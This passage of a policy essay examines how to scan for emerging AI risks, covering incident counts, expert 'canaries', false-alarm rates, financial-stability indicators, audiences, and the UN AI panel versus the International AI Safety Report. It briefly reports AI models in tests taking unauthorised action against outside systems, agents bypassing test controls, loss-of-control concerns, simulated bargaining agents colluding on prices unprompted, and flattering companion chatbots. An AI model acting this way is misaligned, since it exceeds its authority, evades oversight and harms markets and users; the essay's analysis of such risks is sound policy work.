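The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. That may partly explain why the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in has two entries a week apart.

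OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and identifies those whose share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. A theme's share can fall even if the underlying problem has not improved, because shares must add up to 100%. For example, if a database has only two themes, and reports of fake images rise from 40 to 120 a month while reports of privacy violations stay at 60, the privacy share falls from 60% to 33%.

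A team can reduce these problems by counting harms that hospitals or courts record anyway, and by dividing the count by the number of users. If use doubles and incidents rise by 50%, the average user is safer, although more people are hurt. A regulator may care about either figure, so a report should give both.

### Expert judgement and canaries

Experts can warn of a danger before there are any data, but their average answer can change even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 6% and the other half at 18%, for an average of 12%. If the more worried group makes up three-quarters of next year's panel, the average rises to 15%. Asking the same people each time avoids this.

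*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) raises another problem with surveys about when AI will reach some ability. The answers show that experts disagree, but not why, who is right, or what evidence would change their minds. The paper suggests asking experts to help find early warning signs, which it calls canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

The method starts from a feared event or ability. Experts list the milestones on the way to it, then draw arrows to show which depend on which. They watch the milestones that many others depend on and those that cannot be bypassed.

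For the bargaining agents, the feared ability might be keeping prices high across a market without being told to. Experts might decide that agents would need to recognise a rival from one deal to the next, predict how that rival will react to a price cut, and punish rivals who undercut them. If all three depend on remembering earlier deals, memory is the canary. The competition authority would then follow tests of how well agents remember hundreds of deals, even though memory is harmless on its own.

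Cremer and Whittlestone describe two applications, one of which is election manipulation. They recommend asking people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. If interviewees say that voters stop talking when they realise they are chatting with a bot, language experts could map what a more convincing bot would need. Cremer and Whittlestone mention sentiment analysis (detecting opinions and emotions in text) as a possible canary.

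The second application concerns AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones from earlier interviews with 25 experts and drew the arrows themselves. The three abilities that stood out were forming abstract representations, using memory flexibly, and reasoning about things a system can't observe, such as people's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone offer the map only as an illustration because no expert group had checked it.

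The method makes experts show their reasoning, so other people can challenge a particular arrow instead of arguing about a date. But it works only if abilities arrive one after another, with enough time between them to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that reaching a canary could lead to very fast progress on the rest. Since they wrote, developers have improved many abilities at once by training larger models on more data, which makes the order of abilities less dependable. A good map might also show developers what to work on next, although Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits probably outweigh that risk.

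They recommend a low bar for calling something a canary because the maps will contain mistakes. They would rather spend slightly too much on false alarms than miss an important change.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare real threats are. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of real threats but also raises an alarm for 10% of the signals that will come to nothing. If only 2% of signals are real threats, then 1,000 signals include 20 real threats, and the indicator catches 16 of them. It also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980 signals. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

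In general, if r is the share of signals that are real, c the share of real threats the indicator catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

c × r / (c × r + f × (1 − r))

| Real threats per 1,000 signals | Threats caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | About 100 | 4% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |

For most AI risks, nobody knows which row applies. Teams can learn this only by recording what happened after each signal, including those they dismissed.

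Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few threats. If the indicator in the middle row caught every real threat, 17% of its alarms would be right. That share would be 45% if the indicator still caught 80% of threats but its false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 2%.

A second indicator can have a similar effect. If it is equally accurate, its errors are independent of the first's, and the team acts only when both raise an alarm, 57% of the joint alarms will be right, but the team will catch only 64% of real threats. The team gains far less if both indicators rely on the same newspaper articles.

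An indicator can be worth having even if only 14% of its alarms are correct. Under the cost rule described earlier, a 14% chance can easily justify a cheap check, but seldom an expensive law. Staff need to know this rate in advance, because there is about a 40% chance that the first six alarms would all be false, and staff who expected 80% to be correct would probably stop responding to them.

### When a measure becomes a target

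People change their behaviour when they are judged by a number, and the number may then stop measuring what it used to. This is often called Goodhart's law. Akhtar and colleagues think a similar effect helps explain saturation, because developers repeatedly improve their models against the same fixed tests, but the study's data can't prove the cause.

Regulation would make the pressure stronger. Suppose a government reviews any companion chatbot with 100 confirmed harmful replies to minors in a year. A company could get its count down to 99 by making its chatbot safer, or by asking for so much proof that its staff confirm very few complaints. The official count would be the same in both cases.

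Having someone other than the company do the counting helps, as does tracking a second measure that is hard to improve in the same way, such as hospital admissions. For capability tests, Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a test.

Changing the tasks in a test makes it harder to compare results over time. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, it retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the old set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. METR couldn't retest some of the other models because they were no longer available. A team that expects to change its test should run both versions while it still has access to the older models.

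### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The FSB's 2025 report gives a good example of indicators designed for regulators. The FSB started with weaknesses it had already identified, such as banks' dependence on a few AI suppliers, and looked for data on each one. Some of the indicators are direct, such as the number of critical services that rely on a single supplier, while others are proxies that give only indirect evidence.

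Authorities have made the most progress in measuring supplier dependence. In British surveys, the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 18% of the suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The increase is a clear warning of growing concentration, but it doesn't show how badly a bank would suffer if one supplier failed. Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly important to their business.

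Comparing countries is harder. When banks buy a model and modify it, some call it a third-party model and others call it their own. A country's dependence on suppliers could therefore seem to fall just because its banks relabelled their models.

Authorities also collect these figures infrequently. The FSB received 28 responses to its survey, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

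The FSB's lists explain what each indicator could show but don't set levels that should trigger action, so national authorities would have to set their own. For example, if more than five of a country's ten largest banks relied on one AI supplier for a critical service, the supervisor could have six months to test the effects of an outage.

Events outside finance can also matter more than anything banks report. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, gave this warning to finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August 2026. The warning followed cybersecurity tests, at several AI companies and a British government institute, in which models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. A count of AI-related attacks on banks would not have included those events, but the FSB's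 suggested count of incidents at outside AI suppliers might have included some of them.

### Risks with no indicator yet

Some risks have no good indicator. The FSB worries that many firms using similar AI models might buy or sell at the same moment and make a market crash worse. It says direct measures, such as stress test results, aren't currently available. Authorities can count how many firms use each popular model, but two banks may give the same model different data and instructions, so the count shows only that the problem is possible.

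The FSB also finds it hard to identify specific indicators for misaligned AI, meaning systems that behave in ways their developers or users did not intend. It suggests, among other things, measuring the share of critical systems not set up to stay within legal and ethical limits. An authority would have to solve most of the problem before it could count those systems reliably.

A scan that reports only numbers tends to leave out such risks, and readers may take their absence as good news. The student's paper on bargaining agents would not have changed any indicator in the table of families, because no firm had yet bought the agents and no harm had occurred.

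For these risks, a team needs open search and written judgement. It could set aside time each year for reading without a fixed list of topics. For each serious risk that has no indicator, a named person could then write half a page on what has changed since the last report, how good the evidence is and what would change her mind. Written judgements are harder to compare than numbers, so it helps to ask the same questions each time and print the previous answer beside the new one. If something the team could count keeps coming up in the answers, such as the number of wholesalers testing the agents, the team can start counting it.

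## Audience: who will use the scan and who takes part

Good indicators and careful judgements reduce a risk only if they reach someone who can act on them. The London workshop named scientists, policymakers and the wider public as possible audiences for a scan. Each group needs a different account of the same evidence.

| | Scientists | Policymakers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Methods, data and failed attempts, so that they can repeat or challenge the work | Half a page on what might happen, who can act and what it would cost | What is happening, whom it affects and what they can do |
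| Language | Technical terms with exact definitions | The terms of the laws and budgets they work with | Everyday words, in the languages people speak at home |
| Uncertainty | Ranges, margins of error and rival explanations | A probability, the quality of the evidence and what would change the advice | A clear line between what has happened and what people only suspect |
| Timing | Early enough to start research, though a few months' delay rarely matters | Before the decision, even if the evidence is incomplete | While people can still protect themselves or influence a decision |

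Policymakers usually have the least time to read a scan. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policymaker may be able to consider only 15 to 20 half-page summaries, or ten pages at most. *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), by APPG AI, a cross-party group in the British Parliament, is a 50-page transcript and summary of a meeting in the House of Lords. It addresses policymakers, regulators, industry, researchers and civil society together, so each reader has to search for the relevant parts.

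### One finding, written three times

The student's paper on bargaining agents shows what a team has to leave out for each audience. With some invented results added, a version for scientists might read:

> In 31 of 40 simulated wholesale markets, bargaining agents settled on prices 2% to 9% above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. The effect disappeared when the agents could not remember earlier deals. All the agents ran on the same AI model, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

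A researcher could start work from this. A competition official would learn nothing about how much money is at stake or whether she should do anything. Her version might be:

> AI agents that negotiate for companies might raise wholesale prices. The scanning team estimates a 10% chance of this in a €2 billion market, where it would cost buyers €60 million a year. The only evidence is one small experiment. The team recommends starting a €100,000 investigation before the budget closes in March and making no new rule for now.

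This leaves out the agents' memory, which is the best clue to how someone might prevent the problem. The 10% figure also looks more certain than it is, because somebody guessed it from a single experiment.

> Start-ups are beginning to sell AI programs that bargain for companies. In a computer experiment, similar programs kept prices high without being told to, but nobody has found this happening in a real market. Shop owners who see several suppliers raise prices together can tell the competition authority.

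The public version gives no probability or sum of money, so a shop owner can't judge whether the risk deserves more attention than her rent. It does tell her what to do, and her report could give the scanners the second sign they were looking for. But if a newspaper cut the third sentence, readers might think the programs were already costing them money.

It makes sense to write the scientists' version first and base the others on it, so that a reader who doubts a sentence in the short version can look up the evidence.

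### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

In 2003, David Cash and colleagues proposed three criteria for whether scientific advice on the environment and development is likely to influence decisions. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are sound, relevant (their word was "salient") if it bears on a decision the user faces, and legitimate if people believe its authors treated different values and interests fairly.

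Improving one of these can make another worse. If the scanners waited a year for a journal to accept the student's paper, the finding would be more credible but would come too late for the authority's March budget. If they asked the authority what it needed, the report would be more relevant, but wholesalers might suspect that officials had ordered evidence for a rule they already wanted. If 40 governments had to agree on the wording, more of them would accept the result as fair, but they might weaken "a 3% price rise" to "possible effects on markets". The UN General Assembly told its AI panel not to prescribe policy, which makes the panel's reports easier for governments to accept but leaves officials to work out what to do.

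Wintle and colleagues also note that evidence-based policy calls for a solid body of evidence, while horizon scanners look for issues that may not have one yet. Better management can't remove this conflict. When the evidence is weak, scanners can still earn credibility by describing it accurately.

The Royal Society summary suggests that workers are likely to know more than technical AI experts about how organisations function. Including workers in a scan of AI's effects on jobs would make it more accurate as well as fairer.

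### Do decision-makers use scans?

A scan for policymakers succeeds if it leads someone to make a better decision than they would have made without it. A citation isn't enough evidence of this, because a minister can quote a scan to support a plan she already had.

Wintle and colleagues say scans help policymakers most when organisations build them into policy design. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of experienced practitioners, who acknowledge that nobody has tested how effective the process is. Influence is hard to trace because policymakers combine many sources and often don't credit them. Wintle and colleagues also think that scans nobody in government asked for may be more likely to be ignored.

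British experience partly supports them. In the Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012), Sir Jon Day found that scanners often chose their own topics, or worked for people with little idea of how they would use the results. The reports were often long and badly presented, and they rarely explained what the findings meant for policy. Scans that a department had commissioned for its own objectives often had more influence than scans covering several departments.

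Day recommended that the Cabinet Secretary, one of the country's most senior civil servants, take charge of horizon scanning. A small group of department heads would meet every few months to decide what to do about the findings.

The UK government launched a new horizon scanning programme in July 2013, and within a year the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found "substantial weaknesses" in it. UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014) summarises the committee's criticisms. Only civil servants sat on the programme's new bodies. The programme lacked transparency and clear ministerial oversight, and it gave only a marginal role to the Foresight Unit, an existing centre of expertise in the Government Office for Science.

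The government probably made scanning more relevant by moving it closer to the people in charge, but scanning lost legitimacy and access to outside knowledge. The government could have avoided some of this by following Day's other recommendations, which were to involve academics and appoint an outsider to challenge the department heads.

In July 2014, the government promised to consult more outside experts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014). It also merged two scanning teams and gave the programme a web page. That November, Research Professional News reported that the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, still saw a "serious weakness" in the government's response. He said the government was failing to make scanning more open or include a wider range of people. The government had also rejected the committee's proposal to move the Government Office for Science into the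 Cabinet Office.

Civil servants now have more help with foresight. The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes training, a network for people who do futures work, and joint work with a foresight team in the Cabinet Office. Parliament has its own scan, run by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). For *Horizon scan 2024* (2024), POST asked hundreds of experts what MPs and peers might have to deal with over the next five years, and identified more than 100 issues.

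All this shows that the British state scans more openly than it did in 2014, but it is weak evidence that anyone uses the results. Markson (2024), in *Senior MPs urge civil service to 'break cycle of siloed, short-term thinking'*, reports that the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees, still wanted a "profound rethink" after a year-long inquiry. In reply, the government pointed to its new "mission boards" for long-term goals, according to WiredGov's *Government Response welcomed by former and current Liaison Committee chairs*. SOIF, which promotes foresight, is more hopeful about growing skills inside government in *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* (2026). But MPs are still only discussing how Parliament might act as a guardian of the long term.

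A recent briefing on AI seems to have reached the right reader. On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, wrote Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. The next day, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that humans must always keep control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on the subject. He also asked the institute to publish the letter.

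The letter was short and its reader, Burnham, had the power to act, but nobody can tell how much it influenced what he did. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows that he had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He was dealing with a cyberattack on the welfare department too, and suspected that AI tools had made it possible.

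### When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

A warning that people heed can look mistaken afterwards, as with the conservationists' warning about Arctic fishing. Suppose a team issues 20 warnings, each about a harm with a 50% chance of occurring if nobody acts. The scan's users ignore ten of them, and about five of those harms occur. They act on the other ten and prevent four-fifths of the harms that would otherwise have occurred, so only about one occurs.

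Harm has then followed six of the 20 warnings. A critic could call the other 14 false alarms, a rate of 70%. In about ten of those cases the harm would not have happened anyway, but in the other four or so the users prevented it. Counting prevented harms as false alarms makes the team's record look worse when users respond well.

It is fairer to compare the warnings users acted on with the ones they ignored. Harm followed one of the ten they acted on and five of the ten they ignored, which suggests that acting prevented about four harms. But even this comparison can mislead, because users probably act on the warnings they find most convincing. If the harms in those warnings each had a 70% chance of happening without a response, acting prevented about six.

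A scanning team can abuse the same uncertainty by claiming every quiet year as a success. To prevent this, the team should record a testable prediction on the day it issues a warning: what it expects if nobody acts, how likely that is, by what date, and what evidence would show that it was wrong. It can later add who received the warning, what they did and when, what their response cost, and what happened in places that did nothing.

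Inspectors could have tested the Australian rule on used oyster equipment this way, by swabbing every shipment for the herpes virus before cleaning it. If they had found the virus on three of 200 shipments, the danger was real, even if no Australian oyster ever caught it. If they had found it on none of 2,000, and the swabs were reliable, the true share of shipments carrying the virus was very probably below 0.15%, and officials could have asked whether the rule was worth keeping.

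### What to publish

Scans should be public unless there is a specific reason to withhold something, because outsiders can correct mistakes and add evidence. One good reason to withhold a finding is that it could help attackers. If scanners learn that an AI model can break into a common type of hospital software, publishing the method before the supplier fixes the flaw would put patients at risk. Another is that a company may have shared real trade secrets, such as how it trains a model, on condition that its rivals never see them.

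Organizations also keep information secret for worse reasons. Wintle and colleagues explain that a government may delay news of a suspected oyster disease because it fears losing trade, which delays the response. An AI company might withhold the number of children its chatbot has harmed for a similar reason. Information shouldn't count as a trade secret just because releasing it would embarrass a company or reduce its sales.

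Outsiders can't check a restricted version, just as they can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Some restrictions have more ordinary causes. Only civil servants can use the Government Office for Science's library of reports on new technologies, so outside engineers can't point out any errors in the reports, even though they may contain nothing dangerous.

Scanners can often publish a finding without the dangerous part. In the hospital case, they could announce that AI models can break into a widely used system, but at first give the technical details only to the supplier and the hospitals. They could then publish those details 90 days after the supplier fixes the flaw. An independent reviewer with access to everything could state publicly whether the public version is fair. The team should also publish how many findings it has withheld and why.

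Burnham's decision to publish the AI Security Institute's letter lets researchers and opposition politicians judge the advice he received. However, advisers who expect publication may write more cautiously. A sponsor can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start which documents will become public.

### The range of people in the room

People who scan for risks notice what their work has taught them to look for. An engineer may know why companion chatbots flatter their users, but a child psychiatrist is more likely to recognise how that flattery affects a withdrawn 14-year-old. The Royal Society summary recommends including engineers, social scientists and people who specialise in talking with the public.

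Its own list of participants shows how hard balance is to achieve. Of the 52 people who attended the workshop, seven worked for technology companies and one for a trade union. More than half worked for British institutions. That is understandable for a one-day meeting in London, but it would be hard to persuade other countries that a UN scan with the same mix was fair.

Wintle and colleagues recommend a group whose members think differently, and suggest demographic diversity as a good proxy. The proxy is imperfect because 12 economists from 12 countries may all have studied the same models, so a sponsor should check for differences in occupation and experience as well as nationality. Translation, open calls for ideas, and payment for people whose employers won't give them the time also help.

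### Regional differences in what counts as a risk

People in different places can disagree about a risk because their circumstances differ, even when they agree on the facts. For example, an AI program might find 85 of every 100 cases of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A city hospital whose specialists find 95 would miss ten more cases if it replaced them with the program. A rural district with no specialists, where nurses find 40, would catch 45 more by using it. Doctors in the city would call the program a risk, while those in the district might think the greater risk was not having it.

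The UN's proposal presented risks mainly as consequences of using AI. The workshop participants similarly wanted it to include unequal access to computing power, data and skilled people.

A single global score hides such disagreements. If half the experts rate a harm 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3. In the UN's Pulse Check survey, respondents from Africa and Latin America were especially worried about states using AI in war, which a global average would have hidden. Scanners should therefore publish the spread of ratings and the results for each region. They should also let people from each region propose risks as well as rate them.

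### Companies that hold the data

Scanners need data from AI companies, but those companies could gain or lose money depending on what the scan concludes. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate one to make its product seem powerful or to encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Because the bias can go in either direction, scanners can't correct for it by assuming that companies always understate risks.

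The workshop participants suggested anonymous channels for whistleblowers, and tools that collect commercially sensitive information without naming its source. Pooling data hides each company's figures less well when there are few companies. For example, if three companies report their counts of harmful chatbot replies to an independent body, which publishes a total of 900, a company that reported 200 knows that its two rivals account for 700. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure.

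Pooled figures would show how common a problem is, but not which chatbot parents should avoid or which company a regulator should question. The body that collects the data should therefore be able to name companies to the regulator when the harm is serious, and companies should know this before they join.

### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes how to use companies' knowledge without letting the companies write the conclusions. The three wrote it for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative while governments were still negotiating the panel's design. Trager had also attended the London workshop.

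Under their plan, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft a yearly report. The committee would exclude current employees of companies or governments and anyone who earned significant consulting fees from them, but former employees could join. Four working groups of 15 to 20 people each would supply the evidence. Each group could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society.

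Companies and civil society would each have their own advisory council. The companies' council would include large AI developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI. Each council would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. It could also add a footnote to the report if all its members agreed.

This arrangement would let companies supply information and correct errors while independent experts keep control of the text. Morse and colleagues argue that companies may share more if the meetings are regular. Civil society groups can report harms to marginalised people that a company might not notice or mention. Requiring unanimity for a footnote should stop one company from using the report to advertise its own position.

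The plan has several weaknesses. It doesn't oblige companies to reveal anything, so a company could read the drafts, lobby against them and offer no data. Working groups would decide by consensus, which could let one expert with industry ties hold up a finding, although Morse and colleagues want reports to include every credible position. Their definition of a tie mentions jobs and consulting fees but not shares. Someone who left an AI company last month and still owns €2 million of its stock might therefore count as having no ties, though she would probably have to disclose the shares.

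The ban on government employees could exclude too many people. In some countries, professors at public universities are state employees, so a literal reading would exclude them. It would also exclude staff of the AI Security Institute, who have tested models in more depth than most academics can. Morse and colleagues would include the institute by making it vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks.

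They would also give governments considerable power over the result. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the final report. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40, could change the text. Morse and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have approved, and that voting is faster than reaching the consensus the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change requires.

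Letting governments amend the report would probably make it more relevant to them and more legitimate in their eyes, but 27 governments could also vote to soften a finding that embarrassed them all, such as one about their own use of AI surveillance. Dissenting footnotes are much safer because they leave the experts' text unchanged. If states insist on the power to amend, the panel should publish the experts' draft beside the approved report so that readers can see every change.

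## One assessment or several: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have much less control over the UN's AI panel than Morse and colleagues had proposed. Their Oxford plan included a council of 40 states that could amend the report, whereas the actual panel has 40 experts and no government approves what they write. The panel is one of two international groups that now assess AI about once a year. The other writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain in 2023. Both groups had to make the same six choices that a horizon scan requires, although neither really does horizon scanning.

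### The UN panel's mandate and first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and none can work for the UN. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's choices in February 2026. In March, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

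The UN panel's members must synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They have to produce one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Military AI is outside their mandate. The General Assembly can reconsider the whole arrangement in 2027, about halfway through the members' first terms.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In principle, the panel can tell a minister that banning children from chatbots won't protect adults, but not what law to pass. This distinction is hard to maintain. In July, the panel wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, which is close to a recommendation.

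The UN panel called its first report, published on 1 July 2026, "preliminary". It covers seven domains: the science of AI, its uses in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance. The report gives a good deal of space to benefits. In India, for example, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and thousands kept their sight because clinics were ready to treat them. But the report covers all seven domains in 46 pages, so most subjects get only a few paragraphs.

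The panel acknowledged that it couldn't settle several questions. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. That range is too wide for a finance minister to plan a budget around. The panel also couldn't say how much AI helps terrorists make a pathogen, or how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on society. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found little evidence about which work.

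### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 people write it, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and over 100 experts contribute. According to the report's abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel. These nominees comment on drafts, as do companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

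The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider only general-purpose AI, and mainly the "emerging risks" that come with the most capable systems. They examine eight:

- criminal uses of AI-generated content
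- manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- effects on human autonomy

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The report later dropped these subjects, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

The International AI Safety Report is also updated between editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why the first update came out in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. A second update covered risk management. By then, three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

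### The six choices compared

| Choice | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give all governments the same evidence on opportunities, risks and impacts | Help policymakers deal with emerging risks while the evidence is thin |
| Coverage | Development through to downstream effects, mainly of general-purpose AI; nothing military | General-purpose AI only, especially its abilities, misuse and safeguards |
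| Time horizon | The present, with undated short-, medium- and long-term trends | The present, with forecasts and scenarios to 2030 |
| Reporting interval | Yearly, plus briefs when the panel chooses | About yearly, plus updates |
| Indicators | Published test scores, adoption figures and studies | Published test scores and studies, with changes since the last edition |
| Audience | All UN member states, then the wider public | Policymakers, especially those at AI summits |
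| **Does it scan for new signals?** | **No, it assesses existing evidence** | **No, it assesses existing evidence, but adds forecasts** |

The United Nations nevertheless describes its panel as an "early-warning system", which overstates what the panel can do. A synthesis can alert officials to risks that researchers already know about, which is useful because few officials read research papers, but not to risks that nobody has studied. The panel's July report mentions collusion between AI agents only as one item in a list of possible problems. That list would give an official no reason to look at wholesale prices, and the student's paper on bargaining agents would probably be too small and too new to change it.

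The International AI Safety Report comes a little closer to horizon scanning, although its scenarios and forecasts start from questions that people had already identified. For the 2026 edition, the OECD helped develop four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped forecast AI capabilities.

### The argument for two processes

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that the world needed two assessments. The paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It has 24 authors, who don't necessarily agree with every point. Their argument runs roughly like this:

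1. An ideal assessment would be rigorous, up to date and broad, and governments everywhere would accept it.
2. These aims conflict.
3. So no single organisation can achieve all of them.
4. The UN is best at bringing governments together, so it should run a broad assessment in which governments take part, even if each report takes several years.
5. Advanced AI changes too fast for that, so independent scientists should assess its risks at least once a year, outside the UN.

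The aims of an international assessment conflict. Many countries care more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers, so a report limited to advanced AI would bore or annoy them. But a broader report takes longer and gives governments more to argue about. Peer review makes evidence more reliable, but the newest evidence is often unreviewed or held privately by companies. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but they may also weaken those findings.

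Intergovernmental assessments can be slow. Representatives of 195 governments approve each summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and a full assessment takes five to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would have been started before ChatGPT's release, and much of its subject would have changed by the time it was published.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two processes to cooperate without depending on each other. They could share experts and hold joint events, and the UN could formally ask for the other group's reports. Neither should have to wait for the other to publish. Even without a formal link, a good outside report can influence the UN, as the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change did after 2006.

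The argument is persuasive about the conflicts but weaker on the step to two organisations. One organisation can publish a slow, broad report and a quick, narrow one. Pouget and colleagues considered this and feared that political fights over the broad report would spread to the narrow one. That could happen, but it is a prediction about how the UN would behave, and they conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the best choice. (Two of the 24, Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, are also in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report's second edition. This doesn't make them wrong, but they aren't disinterested either.)

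### What has happened since 2025

Pouget and colleagues recommended two processes, with governments closely involved in the UN report. They warned against a purely scientific process under the UN, which they thought might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining much legitimacy. The General Assembly chose something close to that purely scientific process. As a result, two groups of independent experts now write yearly summaries of published research, and Bengio helps to lead both.

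This undermines the argument from speed. The UN worked quickly once governments no longer had to approve the panel's text. The panel published its first report less than five months after its members were appointed, and its first thematic brief, on AI agents, less than three months later. That brief was a quick, narrow assessment of advanced AI, which is what the second process was supposed to provide.

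The argument from depth has held up better. The International AI Safety Report has eight pages on loss of control alone, while the UN panel's July report has a few scattered paragraphs. An official writing a rule for AI developers needs the longer treatment, though the shorter report may be more useful to a minister deciding whether to care about AI at all.

The two assessments still overlap considerably. All eight risks in the International AI Safety Report also appear in the UN panel's report. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and the environment, which removed the overlap on those topics, but the UN panel didn't drop any of its own.

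Dividing the work has also left gaps. Copyright was a topic in the first International AI Safety Report but not in the second, and the UN panel mentions it only in passing. Neither group has a chapter on military AI. Simple scoring programs, like the one in the welfare office, are outside the scope of one report and on the edge of the other's. Each group can reasonably limit its scope, but somebody should check what the two leave out.

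**Conflicting messages** are a smaller problem so far. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In July, the UN panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. In September, its brief on agents led to headlines such as International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The first statement was about what AI could do at the end of 2025, the second was about safety methods, and the third followed a new incident, but a busy official could conclude that the experts had changed their minds twice.

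Some apparent differences between the two assessments are only differences in how they present similar findings. Bengio and colleagues say AI agents can reliably do some programming tasks that take people about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel says the length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months. The first increase is at least threefold in a year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months or faster, so the two statements roughly agree. It would help if each group published half a page listing where its figures differ from the other's, and why.

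Asking the same experts twice wastes some of their time. It also makes the assessments less independent, which worries me less in principle than in its effect on which sources they cite.

Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report at least seven times, including on the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current governance. Readers may mistake agreement on these points for two independent findings, although the UN panel partly relied on the report.

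Bengio's double role probably helps the two groups coordinate better than they would under rival chairs, and the narrower second edition suggests that it does. But if Bengio misjudges a risk, both reports may contain the mistake. As a simple precaution, each group could ask people with no role in the other to review the overlapping chapters.

**Countries outside the narrow process have less say.** This complaint about the International AI Safety Report is fair, since 164 of the UN's 193 members nominated nobody to its advisory panel. Only three of the 29 countries that did are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), while the UN panel has eight African members. The United States also nominated nobody, although American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models the UN panel counted for 2025. American companies and academics took part in other ways.

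The excluded countries lose less than one might expect from these numbers, because the nominees only give technical feedback. All governments can question the UN report's co-chairs in the General Assembly and vote on the panel's future, though they don't write that report either. Those powers are probably worth more to a small country than having one adviser among 32.

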